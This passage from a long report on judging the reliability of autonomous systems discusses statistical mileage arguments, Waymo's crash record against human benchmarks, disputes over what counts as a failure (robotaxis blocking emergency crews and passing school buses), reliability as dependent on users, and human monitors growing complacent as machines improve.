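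The method can never support a claim better than ε, however many clean miles the car drives, because the assessor expressed no belief about lower rates. After one death, a company that wanted to show a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles would need 3.88 billion miles even with θ at 0.9, compared with about 1 billion under two standard priors. The requirement is so high because the least favourable distribution now places the good car at the minimum rate, which the researchers set at one death in a million billion miles. A death in such a car would be extremely unlikely, so a single one shifts belief sharply towards the bad car. Making the minimum rate a thousand times higher cuts the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles, although hardly anyone could check that rate and it has no effect on the clean-record result.

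Zhao and colleagues also warn that an assumption can be conservative for one purpose but not for another. The distribution that gives the least confidence in a bound is different from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, so an assessor who works out one and uses it for the other will get an answer that looks conservative but is too optimistic.

### What the fleets have recorded

Driverless fleets now have enough mileage to test some of these claims. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and data on human drivers' crashes come from police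 records. Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers covering 7.1 million and then 56.7 million miles.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, makes its own comparison using crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies must report even minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police, so the researchers read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known brand. Of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars, they judged 159 reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo on a third approach, which compares insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted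 Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Type of event | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | -95% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | -82% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with an airbag deployment | -82% |
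| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to police | -68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Injury crashes among these | -81% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | -88% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | -92% |

The reduction in serious crashes is based on few events. Waymo's figures imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The exact Poisson method that Waymo uses gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for a count of three, so the reduction could be between 85 and 99 per cent. For crashes with any injury, about 183 for Waymo against an expected 1,024 for human drivers, the range is roughly 79 to 85 per cent. Both ranges ignore uncertainty about the human figures. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's overall crash rate at 0.32 times that of human drivers, with an interval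 of 0.25 to 0.40.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. By Waymo's figures, there were 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected (15 rather than 404), and 93 per cent fewer involving pedestrians (7 rather than 93). Rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent lower, and they account for almost half of the injury crashes that remain. Teoh and colleagues separated the two roles in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, though the interval for that figure includes no difference, and better software can do less to prevent these crashes when the following driver isn't paying attention.

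These results come from people with different interests, and they agree on the direction. They are not fully independent, though, because they all rely on mileage reported by Waymo, and the IIHS researchers also relied on crash descriptions that companies wrote and partly redacted. Researchers can't repeat these analyses for most of Waymo's competitors, which publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files crash reports. But this method doesn't give crash rates, so a company whose cars crashed ten times as often as Waymo's, with the same mix of crash types, would look identical.

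Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside when they crashed. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Waymo answers most of this objection by replying that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the car, fell by a similar amount. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison partly accounts for this by leaving out motorways and giving more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because human mileage records give only annual averages.

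In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The comparison covers only crashes, so it leaves out other failures, such as a taxi delaying a fire engine.

### Whether the record settles the question of deaths

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

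The IIHS figures allow a rough check. Human drivers in the areas studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice RAND's rate, partly because it counts every vehicle involved, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, with a 1.8 per cent chance of one or none and a 6.3 per cent chance of two or fewer. Waymo's record therefore already shows a lower rate than this benchmark with 95 per cent confidence if its count is zero or one, but falls just short of that confidence level if the count is two.

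Waymo's category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, so at most three were fatal, unless some police reports have yet to arrive. The answer may therefore depend on a single crash. Waymo has some reason to be cautious about testing at this stage, because even a fleet with a fatal crash rate 80 per cent below the human rate would have a one-in-three chance of two or more fatal crashes over this distance. The benchmark is also approximate, since it covers 2021 to 2024, excludes Atlanta, and averages over whole urban areas.

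Waymo points to a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal crashes that only an automated car would cause, because those are not in the historical record.

### When the car or the city changes

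All these calculations assume a constant failure rate, but companies keep updating their software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them, and that every version needs some road testing. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions. It argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each comparison, that recent miles make up most of the total anyway, and that studies of automatic braking routinely pool several manufacturers' systems. Pooling gives a fair estimate of the whole fleet's past effect, but a weaker one for the version on the road today. Waymo says it relies on a separate internal assessment to approve each new release.

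Some tests of a single version are becoming possible. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, about 50 million more than three months earlier, and that increase alone matches the distance covered by the IIHS study. Human drivers would have had nearly 200 injury crashes over that distance by Waymo's benchmark, and about one fatal crash by the IIHS benchmark. A release used for one quarter would therefore provide a good estimate of its injury crash rate but almost no evidence about its fatal crash rate.

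Conservative Bayesian inference can carry some evidence from one version of a system to the next. Zhao and colleagues consider a version A that has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, and ask how many clean miles its successor B needs to earn the same confidence. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, B needs about 19 million, more than a quarter of A's total, and if 80 per cent sure, about 170 million.

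The last figure is strange because B would need only 69 million miles if the assessor ignored A's record. A fresh assessment would start with 90 per cent confidence that B met the engineering goal, while this one starts only with the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. An even longer clean record for A can eventually make B's reliability harder to prove. It suggests that A may be exceptionally safe, in which case B is no longer unlikely to be slightly worse, and the method assumes the worst about how much worse B might be. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

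The same mathematics applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in places where Waymo has yet to operate. Their Austin figures show how little the first months in a new city can establish. Waymo's crash rate there was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but this rested on two crashes. By June 2026 the company had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. None of its five areas has much snow, so a northern city would add a condition missing from both the driverless and the human records.

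The clean-record formula also assumes that miles are independent, but failures can cluster when ice or a faulty update affects a whole fleet at once. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this with two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability that one failure immediately follows another. If the second probability is one half, failures come in clusters of two on average. For the same overall probability of failure, there are then half as many clusters, so a fleet must drive twice as far without a failure, 550 million miles instead of 275 million, to support the same claim. A company that ignored clustering would be overconfident after a clean record.

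### Choosing the human driver

Comparing autonomous cars with human drivers requires a crash rate for the human drivers, and analysts' estimates of that rate can differ widely for the same city. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes, about a third of the total, and weights the figure towards the busier districts where its cars spend most of their time. Teoh and colleagues average over the wider urban area and don't correct for unreported crashes, but they also leave out Waymo's minor incidents. Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers in both analyses, by 90 per cent in one and 76 per cent in the other. A fivefold difference in the benchmark could reverse the result for a fleet with a smaller advantage.

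Comparisons also depend on whether the rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles. US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo points out that a fleet's figure counts its own crashed vehicles. Comparing that figure with the human rate for crashes would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as bad as it is.

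Better data could resolve many of those differences, but not which drivers the car should have to outperform. Both Waymo and the IIHS use the average of everyone on the road, including drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes in the figures that Kalra and Paddock cite. The average is useful to a city that wants to know what would happen if driverless cars replaced its present mix of drivers, but less helpful to a sober, careful parent deciding whether to put a child in one. Teoh and colleagues regard both as legitimate research questions, and add that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a car safe.

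Stricter benchmarks exist, though each has gaps. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, and the reductions in claims were only slightly smaller, at 86 per cent for property damage and 90 per cent for bodily injury. Waymo uses a model of a sober driver with eyes on the road when it tests how its software avoids collisions, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Professional drivers might be the fairest comparison for a taxi, but Waymo says that public data on their crashes and mileage do not cover enough outcomes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes work by Chen and Shladover (2024) that did compare driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco.

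The choice of standard changes the mileage required. If a regulator decided that a driverless taxi must match a careful driver who kills half as often as the average one, λ would halve and the clean record would have to reach 550 million miles. If the regulator accepted a car slightly worse than average because it expected the technology to improve, the requirement would fall. Someone has to choose the standard before a statistician can carry out the test. Crash records can't show which standard is right, because that depends on whose risk counts and how much of it people should accept from a machine.

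The decision would also need review as the death rate for human drivers changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. A driverless fleet that just matched human drivers in 1994 and drove the same way afterwards would have had a death rate nearly 60 per cent higher than theirs by 2013.

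## Who decides what counts as a failure

Crashes are fairly easy to count because nearly everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. People agree less about a driverless taxi that blocks a street, or one that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Someone has to decide whether such events count before anyone can calculate how often the taxis fail.

Engineers usually describe failures in a vocabulary that computing researchers began to develop in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the 2004 version, which distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A failure is, as before, a departure from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. The braking program that ignored commands while all four wheels were slipping contained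 a fault from the start. The fault was dormant on dry roads. On ice it caused an error, the lost command, which led to a failure when the taxi did not slow down. Many errors never cause a failure, for instance because a backup channel applies the brakes.

An engineer can't settle all this from a log, because the definitions leave room for opinion. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so someone has to judge or hypothesize the cause. They define correct service as service that implements the system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do. A service can therefore fail by departing from the specification of that function, or by following a specification that describes the function inadequately. The invented taxi that stopped in front of a fire engine arguably failed in the second way. An assessor can't check this by consulting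 the specification, because the dispute is about whether the specification was right.

The same paper defines service as a system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user as a person or system that receives the service. A taxi's passengers are therefore users, but a fire crew blocked by the taxi is not. The paper lists the physical world, administrators, users, providers, infrastructure and intruders as what surrounds a system in use, and the fire crew doesn't fit well into any of these. Its definition of safety covers consequences for the environment as well as for users, but only catastrophic ones. This gap matters little for a database but more for a machine on a public road, where most of the people it affects are not its users.

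### Failure as a judgement

In *Dependability and Responsibility in Context*, Dobson, Sommerville and Dewsbury applied the 2004 vocabulary to systems of people and computers, and found that the term "failure" changed most. For a computer, they argue, the term relies on a clear specification of correct behaviour, and on all competent observers agreeing when the behaviour departs from it. Neither condition holds for human work. They conclude that failure is a judgement, not a behaviour, and that judges may legitimately disagree.

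Dobson and colleagues describe a cancer clinic where consultants had to prescribe each patient's chemotherapy drugs but were busy and often forgot. The clinic then had to cancel the session, which distressed patients who were already very ill. So a nurse checked the day before and, if the consultant had ordered nothing, sent the pharmacy an unsigned order. Pharmacy staff replaced it with a signed prescription when the consultant was free. By the rules, each unsigned order was a failure, but it allowed the patient to be treated. Dobson and colleagues point out that a secure computer system would let only the consultant prescribe. Such a system could leave more patients untreated even if it always met its specification.

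Sommerville, in *System Dependability* (2011), gives three reasons why nobody can decide objectively whether a complex system has failed. Specifications greatly simplify what the system should and should not do, users don't read them, and behaviour that one group wants may be unacceptable to another. Sommerville concludes that nobody can build a system that will not fail, because someone will always object to some of its behaviour. That follows only if one person's dissatisfaction is enough to make an event a failure. People agree on whether many events are failures, and a group that starts out divided can still adopt a definition and count failures consistently under it, though another group with a different definition can count just as carefully and get a different total.

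### Robotaxis and emergency crews

San Francisco has had this disagreement over driverless taxis. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4 on the SAE scale. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 car must manage its own failures and stop safely without a driver. A stop that is safe for the car and its occupants can still block other people.

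In July 2026 San Francisco's first responders complained that driverless cars were blocking emergency routes and delaying them, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). On July 4, dozens of Waymo cars had become stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) adds that some ran out of power and needed towing, though nobody was hurt. A taxi with a flat battery has failed by almost any definition, and a fire engine could not have got past it. A taxi that waited in the jam as intended would also have blocked the fire engine, even though its designers would not count that as a failure.

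Public officials had already decided that the obstruction was a failure when they proposed rules to supply the missing requirement. A San Francisco supervisor proposed fines for cars that interfere with emergency operations, and the mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Congressman Kevin Mullin then introduced a federal bill that would set standard procedures for companies whose cars encounter crews at fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, 2026). By September, San Diego's council was also calling for safeguards (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026).

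### Robotaxis and school buses

Texas law already clearly required drivers to stop for a school bus with its stop signals on, and to stay stopped. Waymo had designed its software to do this, and also to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. The second behaviour is similar to what San Francisco's emergency crews wanted.

The two aims conflicted after Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was obstructing the bus, and drive on to clear the way. The software already had features for avoiding obstruction, but they caused this behaviour only after a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. An incident in Atlanta prompted a federal investigation. NHTSA recorded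 that a driverless car stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off, and passed the extended stop arm.

The number of failures counted in Austin depended on who was looking. The school district's bus drivers had reported none, and the district found the violations only when the news from Atlanta led it to review video from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while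 children travel to and from school.

Waymo's filing lists 12 citations, all for the behaviour the company had identified, and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the software so that its cars no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. After a review that included how often human drivers pass school buses, the company recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined to suspend service. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

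At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB investigators found that on 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car itself worked much as its designers intended, since it stopped, requested help and followed the answer. But if the system is defined to include the remote worker, it failed.

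In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, disputes Waymo's diagnosis. Koopman says that in many of the videos the car does not visibly stop or even slow down, so a theory about cars that stop and then set off again can't explain them. A bus with its door open and signals on isn't about to move, so the cars had no reason to clear its path. If Koopman is right, Waymo removed one fault while others kept causing the same failure.

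Waymo publicly defended itself by saying that its cars injured pedestrians in crashes 12 times less often than human drivers did. Koopman answers that a good record elsewhere doesn't excuse breaking a clear law, and that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation. Waymo's defence therefore defines failure by harm across all its driving, while Koopman defines it separately for each kind of encounter.

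They also disagree about how Waymo compares with human drivers around school buses. Waymo received 24 of the more than 7,000 violations the district had issued, a tiny share. Koopman instead divides by the number of cars, which gives 12 violations per 100 Waymo cars in Austin and about one per 100 other cars. This ignores how far each car drives. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, or about 650 miles for each recalled vehicle, while an average American car covers a little over 200. Adjusting for distance would cut the difference from twelvefold to about fourfold. Waymo's rate would still be higher than that of human drivers, although this estimate assumes that its Austin cars drove as much as the rest of its fleet.

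The case is still open. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But the period after the fix was several times longer than the period before, so this does not show that the fix had no effect. In Austin, five violations in roughly five weeks of school between late November and mid-January suggest a rate somewhat below the earlier 1.5 a week, though the numbers are too small to be sure. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations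 since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

### When every part works

According to Waymo, no part of the car broke in the school bus cases; a feature for avoiding obstruction worked as designed, but at a moment when it should have done nothing. Some engineers take cases like this as evidence that nobody can assess software by itself. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jackson, 2020), a mailing-list post, describes software as one half of a system, the other half being the part of the physical world it controls. Developers program both halves together, so judging the program alone is like hearing one side of a conversation. The operational profile supports this view, since the hypothetical braking program's failure rate rose tenfold when its taxi moved to a colder city.

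Engineers disagree even about whether a design fault makes a machine unreliable. Littlewood, whose work on testing software appeared in the previous section, thought drivers stuck in the rain would take no comfort from hearing that their car was not unreliable and merely had design faults. Holloway (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, replied that drivers would understand the difference and be far more annoyed about the design faults. Holloway wanted to restrict the word "reliability", and the use of probabilities, without narrowing what engineers consider when they assess safety. If the word were used that way, Waymo's recall would be evidence about the safety of its cars but not about their reliability.

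Nancy Leveson, an engineer who devised a widely used method of hazard analysis, distinguishes reliability from safety differently. In her argument, as Dobbe (2025) summarises it in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a single component can be reliable, but safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators, procedures and surroundings. When most accidents came from broken parts, more reliable parts generally meant fewer accidents. That no longer holds, because accidents also come from interactions between parts that all work.

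Reliable components therefore do not guarantee safety. Dobbe's example is facial recognition, which can identify people very accurately for someone who wants to persecute them. A system can also be safe when one of its components is unreliable. Aviation uses AI models to forecast the weather, and some forecasts are wrong, but crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes, so a bad forecast usually leads to financial losses rather than deaths. This works only if the live measurements and the trained pilots are dependable enough to catch the model's mistakes.

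Dobbe uses the argument against the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts published in 2025. The report concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions by general-purpose AI models. Dobbe objects that this treats safety as the reliability of a model's outputs. The report also defines a system as one or more models plus components such as user interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the people who use it and the rules they work under. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can judge a model safe without knowing where and how people will use it. For many safety-critical jobs, Dobbe suggests simpler, more specialised models.

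The objection is sound with regard to definitions, though Dobbe acknowledges that the report recommends system safety methods in one place. The objection gives less reason to stop working on the reliability of models. A software agent that spends money or deletes files within seconds may have no check equivalent to the trained pilot, in which case harm depends largely on how often the model makes a mistake. Dobbe's argument implies that some of the effort should go into adding the missing checks or keeping the agent out of jobs that lack them.

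### Whether a complete specification would settle it

Engineers can answer much of this by saying that a requirement was missing, as they could with the invented taxi. San Francisco's experience partly supports them. If Congress passed Mullin's bill, a taxi that blocked a fire scene contrary to the standard procedures would also violate a written requirement, and its maker's engineers would have to count that as a failure.

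The school buses are a harder test because the requirement already existed and Waymo accepted it. The problem was how the software weighed it against another reasonable requirement after a mistaken prediction. Adding requirements creates more possible conflicts. Ten requirements make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Most pairs will never conflict, but designers have to find the ones that can and decide which requirement should take priority, in traffic situations they may not have imagined. Leveson, as quoted by Dobbe, thinks the most serious software problems arise when nobody understands what the software should or should not do.

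Sommerville thinks a definitive specification is possible for some systems, such as control systems, which react to measurements, and systems for heavily procedural work like air traffic management, but practically impossible for software that serves groups with conflicting needs. If one department needs another to enter data that the second doesn't use, one of them will be unhappy whatever the specification requires. A driverless taxi involves both situations. Engineers can specify its brakes almost completely, but people's needs conflict over where it should stop, because a passenger wants to get out at the door and a cyclist wants the lane kept clear.

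A legislature can settle that conflict by making a rule. A cyclist who dislikes the result then has a complaint about the rule, not the taxi. This works well where a public body has the authority to decide and writes a rule that engineers can test against. But people outside the company then decide what counts as a failure, which is much of what supporters of the sociotechnical account want. The rule may also go out of date. A taxi that stops in its lane may trouble hardly anyone when a city has 20 of them, but become a serious nuisance when dozens stop on the same evening.

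Changing the stated conditions is another way to alter a specification. Koopman argues that Waymo should have moved stopped school buses outside its operational design domain until it could handle them. This would immediately improve the cars' reliability on paper, because encounters with school buses would no longer count. It would help on the street only if the cars then kept away from the buses, which Koopman also asks for, suggesting for example that they avoid known bus routes at school times.

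### Two failure rates from one log

The definition of failure affects the failure count. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has driven a million miles and logged 48 events that somebody might call failures. The company's engineer compares each event with the specification, while a city official compares the same log with complaints from other road users.

| Event | Number | Violates the specification | Other road users complained |
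|---|---|---|---|
| Braked later than the permitted limit, with nobody nearby | 8 | Yes | No |
| Passed a stopped school bus | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped in its lane as designed and delayed an emergency vehicle | 3 | No | Yes |
| Stopped in its lane as designed and delayed other traffic | 20 | No | Yes |
| Kept to the speed limit and annoyed the drivers behind | 15 | No | Yes |
| Total | 48 | 10 | 40 |

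The engineer counts one failure per 100,000 miles and the official counts one per 25,000. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of driving 10,000 miles without one is 0.90 by the engineer's count and 0.67 by the official's. Only the two school bus events appear in both counts, so each count includes failures that the other omits. More driving would make both rates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

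Neither count is obviously right. The official may decide that drivers should not complain about a car that keeps to the speed limit, which would reduce the 40 failures to 25. Complaints also miss whatever nobody notices. If this city's bus drivers reported nothing, as in Austin, and nobody checked the cameras, the two most dangerous events in the table would be missing from the official's count. The eight late stops the engineer counted bothered nobody, but they may be an early sign of a braking fault that will eventually hurt someone.

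The choice of what to count also affects which changes look like improvements. Suppose the company updates the software so that the taxis stop more readily in uncertain situations. Late braking falls from 8 events per million miles to 4, while the stops that delay other vehicles double from 23 to 46. The engineer's total drops from 10 to 6, and the official's rises from 40 to 63.

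## Reliability of people and machines together

The people who work with a machine also affect how often it fails. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in January 2026 might have stayed where it was if a different remote worker had been involved. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that no machine has a reliability independent of its users and surroundings.

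### Reliable for a task and a user

Wood answers critics who doubt that autonomous weapons can distinguish targets reliably enough to be used lawfully. The laws of war require attackers to tell combatants from civilians and from soldiers who are out of the fight, and to aim only at military targets. States must also test new weapons for compliance with these laws. Wood replies that the critics treat reliability as a simple score that belongs to the weapon, and that testing can't produce such a score.

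One simple measure of a rifle's reliability is how often it jams. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may jam more often in a forest, more often still in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can change the rate within an hour. The rate also depends on who is using the rifle. A trained marine clears sand from the breech and keeps it out of delicate parts, and so may have fewer jams in the desert than a novice has in the laboratory.

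An autonomous weapon depends on more people than a rifle does. For one robotic rifleman, Wood lists a roboticist, a computer scientist, an armaments specialist and a crew to transport the machine and its communications equipment. Their training and their speed in countering enemy jamming affect how often the weapon works in combat. Wood concludes that we should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular user operates it. Militaries should therefore compare soldiers who have the autonomous system with soldiers who have conventional weapons, rather than compare a machine with a soldier.

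This undermines blanket assurances as much as blanket objections. A manufacturer that shows its software recognises tanks in photographs better than soldiers do has not shown that a unit using it will hit fewer civilians. Critics can also restate their objection in Wood's terms by arguing that no existing user could operate a given weapon reliably enough in a crowded city.

Wood's most difficult example is the anti-radiation missile, which militaries use against radar stations and jammers. It locks on to the strongest radio source in its search area and generally can't tell a military source from a civilian one. If a crew fires it where both are present, it may destroy the civilian source. Wood says the missile "predictably misbehaves" in this case and blames the crew for using it in the wrong place.

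That verdict fits the engineering account better than Wood's question. If the task is to destroy a military radar in a town with civilian transmitters, the missile is unreliable for almost any user, however predictable it is, except a crew that knows where the transmitters are and fires only when the military one is the strongest. Wood's question also leaves out the people who work at the civilian transmitters, since they don't use the weapon. An assessor can include them by making their protection part of the task.

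### Whether reliability requires predictability

Wood gives another argument that reliability depends on the user. People can hardly call a system reliable in a situation if they can't predict what it will do there, and how predictable it is depends on who is predicting. A dog's owner, for example, may know exactly how it will behave while a stranger has no idea.

"Predictable" can refer to each action or to the overall rate of success. Airline passengers can't predict how an autopilot will move the control surfaces in turbulence, but they can reasonably expect to arrive. Wood similarly accepts in a footnote that combat dogs and human soldiers are opaque and yet may be highly reliable. Reliability therefore seems to require predictability only in the rate of success, which a stranger can learn from a good record. The machine is no less reliable if someone hasn't seen that record. Predictability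 is also not enough, because a rifle that jams on every tenth round is predictable but unreliable.

Wood's conclusion still holds when users act on their predictions. A crew that foresees the missile choosing the wrong transmitter can hold its fire, while a crew without that foresight may hit the wrong target with an identical missile. The marine and the missile crew are better examples than the dog's owner because their knowledge changes how often things go wrong.

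### The user as one more stated condition

An engineer could accept most of this without changing the definition of reliability. A reliability figure has always applied only under stated conditions, and the user can be one of them. The engineer would write

R(t | task, environment, user),

which gives a separate reliability for each combination of task, environment and user. Suppose that in the desert a rifle jams once in 2,000 rounds for trained marines and once in 500 for recruits. The engineer can report both figures. If marines and recruits fire equal numbers of rounds, the average is one jam in 800. The missile would likewise have a high figure for an area with only military radars and a low one for a mixed area.

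The main practical difficulty is the amount of evidence required. Four tasks, five environments and three levels of training make 60 combinations. By the formula for clean records, an engineer needs about 3,000 failure-free missions to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 missions. Testing every combination to this standard would take about 180,000 missions, so assessors would have to assume that some combinations are similar enough to share their results.

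A more basic problem is that the notation treats the user as fixed while engineers improve the machine. Making a rifle jam less often doesn't change the desert where it is used, but a person watching a machine may pay less attention because it rarely fails.

Suppose an autonomous supply drone fails once in 1,000 missions, and a human monitor catches 90 per cent of the failures in time. An uncaught failure then occurs once in 10,000 missions. Engineers later make the drone ten times more reliable. At five missions a day, the monitor used to see a failure about every 200 days but now sees one about every 2,000 days. The monitor relaxes and catches only 20 per cent of failures.

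| Drone and monitor | Drone failures per 10,000 missions | Share the monitor catches | Failures that get through per 10,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original drone, alert monitor | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Improved drone, alert monitor | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Improved drone, relaxed monitor | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |

The drone is ten times as reliable, but the number of failures that get through falls by only a fifth. A smaller improvement could increase that number, because the relaxed monitor misses 80 per cent of failures instead of 10 per cent. The drone must become more than eight times as reliable before fewer failures get through. If engineers made it only five times as reliable, 1.6 failures in 10,000 missions would get through, which is more than before.

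In principle, the reliability calculation should treat the monitor's catch rate as dependent on the drone's failure rate. This requires measuring the catch rate among people who have grown used to the improved drone. At one failure in 10,000 missions, observing 30 failures would take about 300,000 missions. Staging failures would be faster, but a monitor who sees a staged failure every week is no longer watching a machine that rarely fails. The measured catch rate would therefore apply only if the company kept staging failures in normal service.

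Organisations change too, often because a machine has performed well. Managers may assign one person to monitor four drones, shorten the training or stop reviewing minor incidents. A reliability figure for one drone per person would then no longer apply, even though the drone itself had not changed.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, try to add such factors to the standard risk equation, which lists possible accidents with their likelihoods and consequences. They multiply it by a "socio-technical alignment" score between 0 and 2, which combines the technology's transparency, its operators' competence and the organisation's safety culture. A score below 1 lowers the estimated risk and a score above 1 raises it. They apply the idea to a ship-fuelling system in which AI warns operators that leaking hydrogen may soon reach a flammable concentration.

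The score at least makes assessors consider the operators and the organisation. But Flehmig and colleagues do not give a formula for combining its three parts, and their case study is qualitative. The scale may also be too narrow. An assessor who gave the alert drone monitor a neutral score of 1 would have to give the relaxed monitor an 8.

### How well people monitor machines

Experiments support the general pattern, although the drone monitor's 20 per cent is an invented figure. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found that more automation reduced people's workload and improved routine performance, but made people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

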